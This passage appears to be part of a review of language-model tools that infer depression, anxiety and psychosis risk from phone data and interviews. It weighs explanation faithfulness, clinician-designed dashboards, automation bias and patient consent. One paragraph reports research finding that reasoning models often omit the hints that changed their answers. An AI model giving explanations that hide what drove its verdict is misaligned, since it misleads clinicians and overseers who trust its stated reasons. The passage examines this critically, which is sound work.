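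The test results also suggest that the system's verdict often differs from its explanation. Without the rating agent, the system was right about depression in GLOBEM only 37% of the time, less often than if it had always answered "stable", compared with 56% with the rating agent. If the first figure reflects the synthesis agent's conclusions, the rating agent must have changed the answer for at least 19% of students, or about 24 of the 124. The system's accuracy would then depend on verdicts that contradict its most detailed explanation, and that explanation would often mislead a clinician who read it.

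Research on language models in general gives more reason for caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 about 39%. Newer models may do better, but OAK-Mind's prompts include the earlier score, which is very like a hint. The rationale in the example discusses sleep, movement and phone use but doesn't mention the score.

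Something similar may have happened in Feng and colleagues' forecasting study, where two language models seem to have mostly copied the label on a past record they were shown. If a clinic had asked for reasons, either model could still have written a sensible paragraph about the student's sleep.

Plausibility is also a poor guide to accuracy. Ji and colleagues compare two accounts of a student whose depression score stayed at zero. Both accounts describe the student as sleeping worse but moving around more. The full system treated the signals as mixed and correctly predicted "stable". The single-agent version predicted "worsened", with the explanation that the gains "do not outweigh the sleep deterioration". A clinician who saw only the second account would have had no obvious reason to doubt it.

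Running the system twice on the same data could also produce two different explanations. Ji and colleagues set the language model's temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, to a fairly high 1.2. They averaged accuracy over five runs but did not report how often the prediction for a student changed between runs. That would be easy to measure, and a clinic should know it before showing anyone an explanation.

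A proper test of faithfulness would change the model's inputs. When a rationale gave sleep as a reason, a researcher could replace the student's later sleep data with the earlier data, so that sleep no longer changed, and check whether the verdict changed. Changing only the earlier score would show how much the verdict depended on that score, which the rationale left out.

### General rules applied to one person

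OAK-Mind compares people with their own past, so it would not treat six hours of sleep as a change for the worse in someone who always sleeps that long. But it relies on published research to interpret each change. In the audit by Adler and colleagues, morning phone use was associated with less depression in young adults but more in older people. A rule that phone use signals re-engagement would therefore point in the wrong direction for the older group, even when each person is compared with their own past.

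The rules also lose their context before they reach the prompt. A finding about shift workers with insomnia and one about healthy first-year students could end up in the same general sentence. The screening model checked each record for relevance but not for the quality of the research. Some of the literature probably describes the GLOBEM and College Experience students themselves, which would give OAK-Mind an advantage in this test that it wouldn't have with new patients. Any such advantage must be small, because the background knowledge added so little accuracy.

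OAK-Mind's prompts can give the same behaviour opposite meanings for one person. The depression prompt treats more frequent phone use as a possible sign of recovery, while the anxiety prompt links more screen time and more frequent unlocking to higher anxiety. If a student starts unlocking her phone 120 times a day instead of 60, one report could describe this as renewed engagement and the other as a symptom. Both could be true, but a clinician who received both reports would need to know that these interpretations came from the prompts and not from anything observed about her.

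Ji and colleagues accept that the associations may not apply equally to everyone, and suggest that readers could supply missing context, such as an injury that explains why a patient is moving less. This would help when an explanation describes the data correctly but gives the wrong reason for it. To catch the problem with the midnight unlocks, readers would also need to look at the raw numbers.

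### Letting the model choose what to look up

Wang and colleagues' system for cancer survivors, PULSE, gives the language model eight tools for querying the phone data, so it can choose what to look up rather than receive a fixed set of numbers. It might retrieve last night's screen use, then the person's usual screen use at that hour, then similar past cases and their outcomes. Ordinary program code does the counting and averaging, because language models make mistakes with tables of numbers.

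PULSE predicts whether a person currently wants help to change how they feel and whether they are available for it, so that an app could offer support at a suitable time. It doesn't estimate depression. Wang and colleagues tested it on 4,112 completed phone surveys from 50 people. The table gives the balanced accuracy.

| Prediction | Phone data, no current diary entry | Phone data and current diary entry |
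|---|---|---|
| Wants to change how they feel | 0.651 | 0.743 |
| Available for support | 0.713 | 0.722 |

Diary entries helped considerably in predicting whether people wanted to feel different, but hardly at all in predicting whether they were busy. This makes sense, since a phone can more easily record whether someone is busy. PULSE is meant for times when people don't fill in the diary, but it was tested only on times when they had completed a survey. People who ignore a prompt may be busier or more distressed than those who answer it.

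The list of queries makes the model more transparent than a narrative alone would, because a reader can check, for example, that the model retrieved the person's usual screen time before labelling last night unusual. But the list doesn't indicate which results affected the prediction. It is also unclear whether a model that chooses its own queries is more accurate than one given a fixed summary. Wang and colleagues compared the two designs, but the version with tools also had more of the person's history, so any difference in accuracy could come from the extra information.

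The comparison by Feng and colleagues is less encouraging for language models. Their best forecasts came from a Transformer, a neural network for sequences, which reached a macro-F1 of 0.58 after training on the students' own records. Language models generally did worse than both neural networks and traditional models. Showing a language model a few labelled examples worked better than fine-tuning it or giving it no examples. Feng and colleagues attribute the weak results to language models' difficulty with numbers and with change over time.

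These findings are compatible with OAK-Mind's, because Feng and colleagues had far more data and tested on students who were also in the training data, which favours a trained model. OAK-Mind was tested on new students and compared with models that had few examples to learn from. Ji and colleagues also adapted four simpler ways of prompting a language model from earlier research. For depression in GLOBEM, these scored between 0.29 and 0.34, all worse than always answering "stable". One of the four came from a study by Yuan and colleagues in which language models had outperformed traditional ones on patients with depression, but only after fine-tuning or with examples in the prompt. A service with years of its own labelled data should probably train a conventional model, and could still use a language model to put the result into words.

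### What teenagers type

Language models should be better suited to text than to step counts. According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Smartphones and Teen Depression* (2026), researchers led by Isaac Treves found that language models could analyse teenagers' phone data, including what they type, and predict depressed mood within days. The release also describes the language models as better than older algorithms. The team is developing an app that would respond to such predictions by nudging teenagers towards more positive thoughts. A mistaken nudge does less harm than a mistaken call to a parent, so the app could be useful even if its predictions were too inaccurate for alerts. As with sensor data, the predictions would first have to be more accurate than a guess based on each teenager's usual mood.

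One advantage of text is that the rationale can quote the words that prompted it, so a reader can judge them directly. Quoting them would also expose private messages to that reader.

The words can still mislead. *Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* reports that only 0.06% to 0.39% of entries contained suicide-related language, and that most of those did not express a genuine current risk. If a teenager typed 10,000 entries and ten contained such language, a program that found nine of the ten and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce about 109 flags. About 100 of these would be false, and most of the other nine would not express a genuine current risk.

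*In their own words* (Treves, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) presents case studies of what adolescents typed before suicide-related hospitalisations. These cases can suggest what to look for, but they include only teenagers who went to hospital, so they cannot show how many others type the same things and never need hospital care.

In the study of keyboard entries, a list of words and phrases compiled for young people detected suicide-related language better than a language model given a few examples. The list is also transparent, since anyone can see which phrase triggered a flag. But it cannot distinguish a joke or a song lyric from a threat, so the researchers used a language model for that harder judgement.

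## MIND and CHiRPE, explanations designed with clinicians

Ji and colleagues did not test whether clinicians could use OAK-Mind's explanations. Two systems from January 2026 were designed by first asking clinicians what they needed. MIND (Multimodal data Integrated Narrative Dashboard) turns a patient's clinical notes, questionnaires and sensor data into short written statements. CHiRPE (Clinical High-Risk Prediction with Explainability) estimates whether a person is at high risk of psychosis and groups the reasons for its estimate by symptom.

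### How clinicians shaped MIND

In *MIND*, Zou, Ryu and colleagues (2026) went through seven prototypes with three psychiatrists and two psychologists, in one-hour sessions over two months. The early prototypes were mostly charts, which the experts found overwhelming and less familiar than text. One psychiatrist pointed out that clinicians often have only about five minutes to review a patient's information before a session.

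The experts asked for short, plain sentences, with charts available on request. They wanted to know which dates each statement covered and wanted every statement to link back to the data so they could check it. They thought AI could pick up subtle patterns but did not want it to diagnose or prescribe.

The finished dashboard opens with a summary of the last session's notes, followed by a set of cards. Each card gives one statement, which the designers call an insight, for example that the patient is going to bed earlier and her sleep pattern is shifting. A button on the card opens the charts and text passages that support it. MIND produces the insights in four steps.

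1. A language model, GPT-4.1, reads the notes and transcript of the last session, writes questions that a clinician might ask and checks which data could answer them.
2. Ordinary statistical code compares the data from before and after that session, tests for trends and picks out unusual days. The language model also searches for extreme values, using a script to fetch the real numbers.
3. Code puts each result into a fixed sentence, such as "average sleep decreased from 7.1 to 6.4 hours".
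4. The language model combines these sentences into insights of fewer than 15 words and records which results support each one.

This division of labour should keep most of the numbers correct, but the system always shows some insights. If no result passes the statistical tests, the model still has to write an insight from the results that failed. In another step it must produce at least 15 "clinically relevant" insights, of which four to six are shown. A patient with an uneventful month would therefore still appear to have several things worth discussing. If the code compared all 17 measures in the researchers' test at the usual 5% threshold, and the measures varied independently, there would also be a 58% chance of at least one apparent change when nothing had changed.

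### Insights instead of a score

Zou and colleagues did not show a predicted score, partly because models that predict mental health from sensor data barely work on new datasets, as the GLOBEM tests confirm. A score also gives a clinician little help in choosing a treatment. If a patient's predicted PHQ-9 total rises from 11 to 14, the clinician knows only that something may be wrong. If she reads that the patient's bedtimes became irregular after the second week, she can ask about that change.

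The first reason is strong, but leaving out the score makes errors harder to measure. Researchers can compare a score with a questionnaire and count the errors, but they can't easily do that with "fluctuating sleep quality", a phrase from one of MIND's insights. The insights still contain interpretation, because MIND pairs each fact with what it implies about the patient's condition. A card that presented less travel as a sign of withdrawal could be wrong for some groups, as the model that Adler and colleagues audited was, but nobody would have measured how often.

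### Sixteen clinicians compare two displays

In the main test, 16 licensed clinicians each reviewed two simulated patients, one with MIND and one with FACT, a comparison display. FACT used the same data and computed facts but kept the four types of data in separate tabs. The researchers built the patients from GLOBEM students' records and added notes and interviews based on training videos. Clinicians had six minutes for each patient, then summarised the patient's condition aloud and later rated both displays from 1 to 7. A dagger marks differences that were not statistically significant.

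| Rating | MIND | FACT |
|---|---|---|
| Reveals hidden information | 5.75 | 3.93 |
| Brings different types of data together | 5.94 | 3.94 |
| Saves time | 6.25 | 4.69 |
| Helps communication with patients | 6.38 | 5.13 |
| Tells a coherent story | 5.50 | 4.31 |
| Makes review efficient | 5.94 | 4.81 |
| Supports clinical decisions | 5.68 | 4.62 |
| Easy to interpret | 5.63 | 5.13 † |
| Trustworthy | 5.93 | 5.87 † |
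| Clinically relevant | 6.13 | 6.13 † |

All 16 clinicians preferred MIND. Because FACT had the same data, the preference must come from how MIND selects, combines and presents the data. But the researchers did not grade the spoken summaries, so it is unknown whether clinicians understood the patients better with MIND. The rating for saving time is also only an impression, since everyone had six minutes, and workload scores on a standard questionnaire did not differ. The participants were already keen on AI, with an average attitude score of 8 out of 10.

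Several clinicians said they trusted MIND because they could check the raw data. Zou and colleagues report that most did check it, but two seemed to trust the system too readily, one of whom said, "I trust AI fully." MIND also doesn't show how certain an insight is, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation.

### CHiRPE's predictions from interviews

*CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses speech from clinical interviews rather than passive sensing, but it is relevant here because its developers tested several ways of presenting the reasons for the same model's predictions. They used 944 transcripts of interviews with 581 people aged 12 to 30, from 24 clinics in several countries. About 84% of the transcripts came from people at high risk of psychosis and the rest from healthy volunteers.

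The interview, called PSYCHS, covers 15 symptom areas in a fixed order. Software recognises the standard questions and uses them to split the transcript into parts. One language model summarises each part in the third person, and a smaller one, BERT, classifies each summary as high-risk or healthy. The majority classification becomes the result for the whole interview.

CHiRPE was more than 90% accurate with each of three versions of BERT, but always answering "high-risk" would be right about 84% of the time. Sensitivity and specificity, given here for ClinicalBERT, are more informative.

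| Input | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript without splitting or summaries | 96% | 40% | 68% |
| CHiRPE | 93% | 81% | 87% |

Arranging the interview by symptom makes the explanations easier to read and seems to have improved the predictions as well. Some of that improvement may only reflect a different cut-off. With standard BERT, accuracy rose from 84% to 91%, but the AUC, which does not depend on a cut-off, rose only from 0.94 to 0.95, so the simpler model already ranked people almost as well.

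CHiRPE recognises a current high-risk state and does not forecast who will develop psychosis. Clinicians also use the PSYCHS interview to identify that state, so the model probably learned to reproduce the interviewers' judgements. It could save clinicians time on scoring, but someone would still have to conduct the interview.

CHiRPE's alarms would also be less reliable in an ordinary clinic. If 20 of 100 patients were at high risk and its sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, it would flag about 19 of those 20 and 15 of the other 80. Its positive predictive value would then be about 55%, compared with 96% in a group like the study's. Specificity might well fall too, because patients not at high risk would often have depression or anxiety, unlike the healthy volunteers.

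### Symptoms and sentences instead of single words

Standard SHAP displays for text show how much each word contributed to the prediction. Fong and colleagues added up these contributions within each symptom area. They also tried two text formats, one showing the sentence that raised the risk estimate most and the other giving a short narrative with a quotation from the interview. Twenty-eight psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants rated how interpretable each format was, from 1 to 5.

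| Format | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of single words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by contribution | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| One narrative | 4.08 |
| Several narratives | 4.21 |
| Key sentence | 4.25 |
| Symptom chart with one narrative | 4.32 |

The experts clearly preferred symptoms and sentences to isolated words. The combination of chart and narrative came first, but the four formats that include sentences were only 0.24 points apart, too small a difference to identify the best format with 28 participants.

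The popular text formats are also further from the model's calculation. BERT classifies summaries, so the "key sentence" is a language model's description of the patient, not the patient's own words. A third language model writes the narrative, and each rewriting can change the meaning. The key sentence presents only the strongest evidence for high risk, while the symptom chart, which the experts rated lower, shows evidence for and against it. The experts judged how easy the formats were to interpret, not how faithful they were.

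### A weekly report at Beth Israel Deaconess

Clinicians at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston already use phone data in treatment. Their Digital Clinic runs an eight-week online programme, mainly for adults with mild to moderate anxiety or depression. An app called mindLAMP records movement, location and screen use, and asks for three short ratings a day and longer questionnaires each week. Lim, Bodner and colleagues, in *Integrating Data Visualizations Into Digital Mental Health Care*, describe how 15 clinicians and three supervisors helped to design a weekly report over four rounds of feedback. (Another team designed *mindLAMPVis as a Co-Designed Clinician-Facing Data Visualization Portal* for schizophrenia.)

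The group settled on six types of chart:

- dials for data quality, completed surveys and practice exercises
- symptom scores over time, by day and by week
- hours of sleep
- radar charts that compare the start, middle and end of treatment
- graphs that overlay behaviour and mood
- a grid of correlations between behaviours and daily ratings

Clinicians found it hard to tell poor data from real changes, so the designers marked incomplete data in red. They also highlighted changes that might affect treatment. Patients wanted to know which ups and downs were normal, so the designers added shaded bands to the graphs. They also added notes about shift work and academic deadlines to the sleep charts.

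A "digital navigator", a trained staff member who does not provide therapy, goes through the report with the patient for 30 minutes a week and leaves a note for the clinician. If the patient and the navigator disagree about what a pattern means, the navigator records the patient's view. These sessions give the navigator time to ask whether illness, travel or a forgotten phone explains a pattern, but the clinic has to pay for them.

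Lim and colleagues illustrate the approach with one patient, a student in his late twenties with anxiety. In the second week, the correlation grid showed less anxiety on days with more steps, and the student agreed that he felt worse when he stayed indoors. The correlation led to a useful conversation about exercise, but it was weak evidence. The grid had at most about 14 days of data, and with so few days a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.53 to pass the usual test for chance. Five behaviours and three ratings give 15 correlations, so at least one would probably pass by luck. The student's agreement isn't an independent check either because, as Lim and colleagues note, people may accept patterns that fit what they already believe.

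By the sixth week, the student had stopped doing the app's exercises, but his weekly anxiety scores kept falling. Lim and colleagues take this as evidence that he had absorbed the coping strategies. His scores could also have fallen for reasons unrelated to the exercises. Without a comparison group, it is impossible to tell which explanation is right, or whether the report improved his care.

### What clinicians need from a display

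The three projects produced similar requirements and met them unevenly.

| Requirement | MIND | CHiRPE | Beth Israel report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to symptoms | Biological, psychological and social categories | 15 symptom areas | Behaviour and mood on one graph |
| Change from the patient's own norm | Compares data before and after the last session | None, uses one interview at a time | Trends, with bands for normal variation |
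| Access to underlying data | Charts and source text behind each card | Quotations in the narratives | Daily values, but no precise locations |
| Uncertainty | Not shown | Not part of the formats tested | Data quality only |
| Missing data | Gaps visible in the charts | Not addressed | Colour codes for completeness |
| Fit with a short appointment | Insights of fewer than 15 words | Short summaries | Two core pages and a navigator's note |

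The largest gap is information about uncertainty, and one more line of text could do much to fill it. A card could read, "Average sleep fell from 7.1 to 6.4 hours. Usual monthly range: 6.2 to 7.5. Based on 9 of 28 nights." The last two sentences would let a clinician see in a few seconds that the drop was within the patient's normal range and that two-thirds of the nights were missing, whereas the first sentence alone would suggest a decline.

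Clinicians also want to know what they can change. In *Developing a Suicide Risk Prediction Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, a 2026 case study, data scientists prioritised predictive accuracy until clinicians asked which factors contributed to a patient's risk and which they could modify. Explaining a prediction can answer only the first question. Even if time at home raises a patient's score, going out more may not help, because the depression may be keeping the patient indoors.

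### Whether explanations help clinicians reject wrong advice

Ratings can show that clinicians like an explanation, but not that it improves their decisions. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (2026), three types of explanation all increased clinicians' self-reported trust in and understanding of a model. Greater trust is useful only if clinicians stop trusting the model when it is wrong, which researchers can test by deliberately showing them wrong advice.

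*How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) reports an early experiment in psychiatry with discouraging results. In it, 220 American clinicians, 89% of them psychiatrists, chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. Each clinician saw five cases without advice and 12 with a recommendation, which was wrong in four of them. Five specialists had scored each drug for each patient as 0 (poor), 0.5 (fair) or 1 (best). Without advice, the clinicians' choices averaged 0.357.

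| Explanation | Score with correct advice | Score with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| A sentence with no useful content | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Four facts from the patient's history | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

Across all explanation types, wrong advice lowered the average score to 0.299, a small effect (Cohen's d = 0.16, or 0.16 standard deviations). The drop was largest when the advice came with facts from the patient's history (d = 0.28), the format most like a list of SHAP features, but scores with wrong advice did not differ significantly between explanation types. The experiment therefore shows that explanations failed to protect clinicians from wrong advice, but not that they increased its harm. The clinicians' confidence hardly changed, so they were mostly unaware that they had been misled.

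The true effects may be larger, because some participants may have answered carelessly. The researchers recruited participants online over two days and offered a $20 gift card. The 45 participants who called themselves extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, about as often as someone picking at random from the 24 scored drugs. Since two-thirds of the recommendations were the specialists' top choice, attentive clinicians should have agreed with them more than 5% of the time without reading the advice.

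*Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested an autism diagnosis tool that is closer to CHiRPE. In the study, 21 clinicians and trainees received real case notes, half of them with software that underlined relevant behaviours, linked them to diagnostic criteria and suggested a diagnosis. Accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. When the software was wrong, trainees were never right and fully trained clinicians were right 67% of the time, but these figures seem to rest on only ten decisions (none of four correct for trainees, four of six for trained clinicians). If training made no difference, a split at least this favourable to the trained group would still occur about 7% of the time.

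### Expertise and the format of advice

Larger experiments come from other specialties. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to tell melanoma from harmless moles. Participants received an AI prediction, either alone or with an explanation. A language model wrote one version of the explanation. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

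| Advice | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Prediction with language-model explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The explanation made people follow the AI more, whether or not the AI was right. On these figures, adding the explanation helps overall only if the AI is right more than about 58% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right 83% of the time, but most of the GLOBEM algorithms described earlier fell below 58% on students from a new year. The experiment tested members of the public on melanoma, so the results may differ for clinicians using mood predictions. Even so, a persuasive explanation is a poor addition to a model that is wrong almost half the time.

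Doctors appeared to resist the errors. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account from the lead researcher's university, says that their accuracy held steady when bad advice came with a convincing explanation. However, the 153 primary care doctors had a harder task, naming a skin disease from a photograph. Without AI, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen much.

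Radiologists did worse in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion?*. In it, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and, less steeply, from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

The most favourable result for explanations also comes from radiology. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) assigned 101 radiologists to work without AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Advice with step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points compared with working without AI (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and by 7.2 points compared with a diagnosis with little or no explanation.

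Spitzer and colleagues' figures give little support for their conclusion that step-by-step reasoning helped doctors to spot the AI's errors. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the step-by-step advice 30% of the time, the plain advice 31%, and a list of possible diagnoses, each with a short justification, 80%. Part of the gain from step-by-step reasoning came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned this way and 75% when it didn't. An advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for this, so the reasoning may have persuaded doctors to accept more of the correct diagnoses.

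*When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, a review of AI reasoning and trust, reaches a similar conclusion about explanations in general.

According to this 2026 paper, almost every kind of explanation changes how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, but doesn't necessarily help them tell good advice from bad.

Acting on a wrong label can produce evidence that seems to confirm it. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI wrongly classified some simulated patients as highly sensitive to a drug. Most physicians gave those patients more doses and then judged the drug more effective for them, regardless of how reliable they thought the AI was. Something similar could happen if a card lists withdrawal as a patient's response to stress and the clinician then asks mainly about withdrawal.

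In the dermatology experiments, both doctors and the public did worse with wrong advice if they saw it before making their own judgement. MIND's designers intend clinicians to read it before a session as well as during one, so clinicians may see its account of the past month before hearing the patient's. They could avoid this by asking the patient about the month before opening the dashboard, though doing so would take time from the appointment.

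None of these experiments tested a display like MIND, which offers observations but no recommendation. Zou and colleagues could adapt their study to test one by planting a false insight in some of the simulated patients' dashboards, such as "sleep has become more regular" when most nights of data are missing. They could then count how often clinicians repeat it in their spoken summaries. Comparing dashboards with and without the number of missing nights would show whether that information helps clinicians catch the error.

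## Interviews with patients, families and clinicians about what they need to know

The MIND and CHiRPE teams asked clinicians how they wanted to see a patient's data. Other researchers have asked teenagers, parents and clinicians what they would need to know before accepting such a system. Most of this evidence comes from one project at Baylor College of Medicine in Houston, whose researchers interviewed 102 people in 2023. The interviews were about "computer perception", the project's term for software that infers a person's mental state from phones, wearables, cameras or microphones. Some answers therefore concern faces and voices rather than sleep and movement.

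The project has produced several papers. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai and colleagues, 2025) examines what would make people trust a result. It uses 80 of the interviews, with 20 adolescents aged 12 to 17, 20 of their caregivers (mostly mothers), 20 clinicians and 20 developers. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Health Care* (Kostick-Quenet and colleagues, 2026) examines benefits and risks, and includes 21 scholars of ethics, law, policy and philosophy. *What patients and caregivers want to know when consenting* (Sonig, Deeney and colleagues, 2024) uses only the interviews with the adolescents and caregivers.

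The papers share participants, so one paper's findings cannot confirm another's. The adolescents came from a laboratory study of sensing tools, so they had seen this kind of data collected, but they had to imagine a clinician using it in their care. Nine of the 20 adolescents had no diagnosis or symptoms, and depression is not among the diagnoses listed for the rest. Seventeen of the 20 clinicians also did research or developed tools, so they probably knew more about the technology than most of their colleagues.

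### What each group wants explained

The table shows how many people in each group of 20 raised the main criteria for trust that Rai and colleagues identified.

| A result is trustworthy if... | Adolescents | Caregivers | Clinicians | Developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It fits the person's own beliefs or experience | 7 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| It agrees with other trusted sources, such as a doctor | 5 | 8 | 8 | 1 |
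| The model learned from enough people of different kinds | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Tests show that it is accurate and consistent | 3 | 3 | 7 | 6 |
| People can see which data led to it | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The criteria and cut-offs are clear | 1 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| It supports the clinician's judgement without replacing it | 0 | 5 | 5 | 2 |

These counts are a rough guide at best. The last row includes no adolescents, yet Rai and colleagues quote two who wanted a doctor's judgement as well as the computer's. The two rows about explanations include few adolescents, but Sonig and colleagues found that 18 of the same 20 wanted to know about the evidence for a result, how the system had reached it or how to challenge it. Their category is much broader, and people may care about things they don't mention in a 45-minute interview.

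Sonig and colleagues found that fewer caregivers (12 of 20) than adolescents (18) raised these questions. More caregivers than adolescents asked about consent and control (15 against 7) and about how the tool would help in treatment (19 against 13). If the two groups were alike, a gap as large as 18 to 12 would appear by chance about once in 15 comparisons, and one as large as 15 to 7 about once in 40. The difference on consent and control is therefore more convincing, though Sonig and colleagues compared seven topics and did not intend the counts for statistical testing.

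Several adolescents wanted to see what the device had picked up about them, so they could compare it with what they remembered. Caregivers asked what people ask about a new drug, such as how many patients had tried it and what to do about a result. One wanted only the key findings behind a diagnosis, while another wanted everything, including the raw data. A clinician asked about a questionnaire-style threshold, "Why is the cutoff 15 and not 20?" Developers worried more about the data, which can be unreliable if someone wears a watch loosely or misses a software update.

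A list of SHAP values would give patients, families and clinicians only part of what they need to know. A teenager could see that short sleep raised her score, but her mother could not see whether the system had worked for other teenagers, and her psychologist could not see why that score triggered a warning.

### Trust in results that people already believe

Rai and colleagues consider agreement with existing beliefs a dominant influence on trust. Adolescents were more inclined to believe a result that matched how they felt, and clinicians were more inclined to believe one that matched their own impression. "Dominant" is a strong word for a criterion that 17 of 80 people raised, or 22 if the trusted source is someone else. Still, if people accept only the results they expect, a monitoring system can make them more confident without telling them anything new.

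But it is often sensible to distrust a surprising result from a weak model. Suppose a clinician is right about 80% of patients and a model about 60%, and their errors are unrelated. The clinician is then right 86% of the time when the two agree and 73% of the time when they disagree. If they disagree, she should usually keep her own view but treat the disagreement as a reason to ask more questions.

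Patients have an even better reason to trust themselves. If a teenager has just reported on a questionnaire that she has not been feeling down, a model trained to predict that answer provides no independent evidence that she is wrong. It may still draw attention to something she hasn't noticed, such as a month of later bedtimes, but this doesn't measure her mood better than her own answer does.

People also judge a tool by who provides or uses it. One clinician told Rai and colleagues that patients question tools from Google or Amazon but accept those from the Department of Veterans Affairs. Another would be reassured if a respected colleague used the tool. Trusting others' judgment saves time, but it can leave a patient relying on a doctor who relies on a colleague, when none of them has tested the model. Rai and colleagues suggest that hospitals set up review boards to vet these tools before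 clinicians use them, which would give this trust some basis.

### What a clinic should tell a patient

The interviews point to seven questions that a clinic should answer before it starts collecting data. The answers below are for an invented clinic.

| Question | Example of a clear answer |
|---|---|
| What do you collect? | Hours of sleep, daily steps and the number of screen unlocks. We do not collect messages, sound or your location. |
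| Who sees it? | Your psychologist. Your parents see only what we have all agreed on. |
| When does someone look at it? | The day before each appointment. Nobody checks it at night or at weekends. |
| What does the result mean? | It estimates how you would answer a short questionnaire about the past two weeks. It is not a diagnosis. |
| How sure is it? | Of every 16 patients it flags, about seven turn out to score above the cut-off. |
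| How can I correct it? | Add a note in the app. Your psychologist will see it next to the result and discuss it with you. |
| How can I stop? | Switch off any sensor, for a day or for good. Your treatment will continue, and we will not treat the gap as a symptom. |

Patients may not know which data are sensitive. A developer quoted in *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare*, the 2025 preprint by Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, said that people worry about GPS but not accelerometers, even though movement data can also identify a person. *From cognitive screening to digital phenotyping*, which is about detecting cognitive decline, adds that people should know whether a system stores raw recordings or only figures calculated from them, and whether their data will train other models.

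Most of the adolescents and caregivers were reluctant to let anyone outside the clinical team see the data, according to *Perceived Sensitivity of Sensor-Based Digital Health Data* (2026), another paper from the Baylor project. Many also overestimated how well existing rules protected it. A clinic that says only "your data are protected by law" may therefore mislead people, even if the statement is true.

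Product labels can make a result harder to understand. *Digital Phenotyping as Felt Informatics* (Bogdanova, Cila and colleagues, 2025) examined three commercial apps as part of a theoretical argument about design. One app, Sonde, rated how "crisp" or "sluggish" a user's voice was, based on the average length of the vowels. Demonstration images for another, Behavidence, showed a 64% similarity to people with ADHD. This figure measures similarity, not the chance of having ADHD, and a user could not tell how many people without ADHD would get the same score.

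The question about certainty is the hardest for a clinic to answer, because the clinic first has to test the model on its own patients. Martinez-Martin, Insel and colleagues had already written in *Data mining for health* (2018) that people would need to know what a system could infer about them and how likely those inferences were to be wrong.

Being allowed to stop sharing data does little for patients who fear they would lose care if they did. A clinician interviewed for the Kostick-Quenet preprint described settings where people could get care only by giving up all their data. A pause button would also have to keep the pause from affecting the prediction, since some models, including several in MONDY, use gaps in the data as a predictor.

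### Conflicts over access and attention

Parents and teenagers seem to worry about different things. In the analysis by Kostick-Quenet and colleagues, 18 of 20 caregivers raised possible harms to patients, compared with 4 of 20 adolescents. One parent said that a parent's observations should count at least as much as the data. A teenager said there would be times when they didn't want to share. The papers give results by group, so they do not show how often a parent and their own child disagreed. The sample also probably leaves out the sharpest conflicts, since a teenager who refused all monitoring is unlikely to have joined a sensing study.

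Suppose a 15-year-old shares her sleep data with her psychologist, and her mother, who is worried about self-harm, asks for her location as well. The girl may start leaving her phone at home if the psychologist agrees, which would lose the sleep data too, but refusing would leave the mother worried and uninformed. They could instead agree beforehand on the conditions under which the psychologist will phone the mother. The mother would then get help when it mattered without being able to track her daughter's location.

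Clinicians may not want all the data either. One said that seeing information a patient had not chosen to share was like hearing something from a child's parent and having to keep it secret from the child.

Patients and clinicians can also have different ideas about who is monitoring the data. Nghiem, Adler and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 psychiatrists and one psychologist in the New York area for *Understanding Mental Health Clinicians' Perceptions and Concerns*. The clinicians generally looked at passive data only when patients brought it to them. They did not want a live feed, partly because they already had too much to read and partly because they feared liability if they missed something. One said that nobody wants to learn on a Saturday afternoon that a patient is suicidal, but that hearing about a large change in a score half an hour before an appointment would be useful.

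A patient who wears a watch all day could easily assume that someone will notice if she gets worse. An ethics scholar in the Baylor study called this a "false safety net". Monitoring could be more dangerous than no monitoring if this assumption made her less likely to phone for help.

The New York clinicians suggested ordering passive data as they would a laboratory test, for a specific reason and with a set time to read the result. They also proposed limiting continuous monitoring to short periods, like a course of medication. Both ideas would make clear who was responsible for reviewing the data, but they would give up the constant coverage that makes passive sensing attractive.

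### Effects of seeing a prediction

An explanation can affect the person it describes, and one worry is that people will trust the device over their own sense of how they feel. A teenager told Rai and colleagues that if a result matched a feeling that was just starting, they would latch on to it: "It wasn't there before, but now I'm thinking about it." Several clinicians feared that patients would reflect less on their feelings if sensors seemed to be doing it for them.

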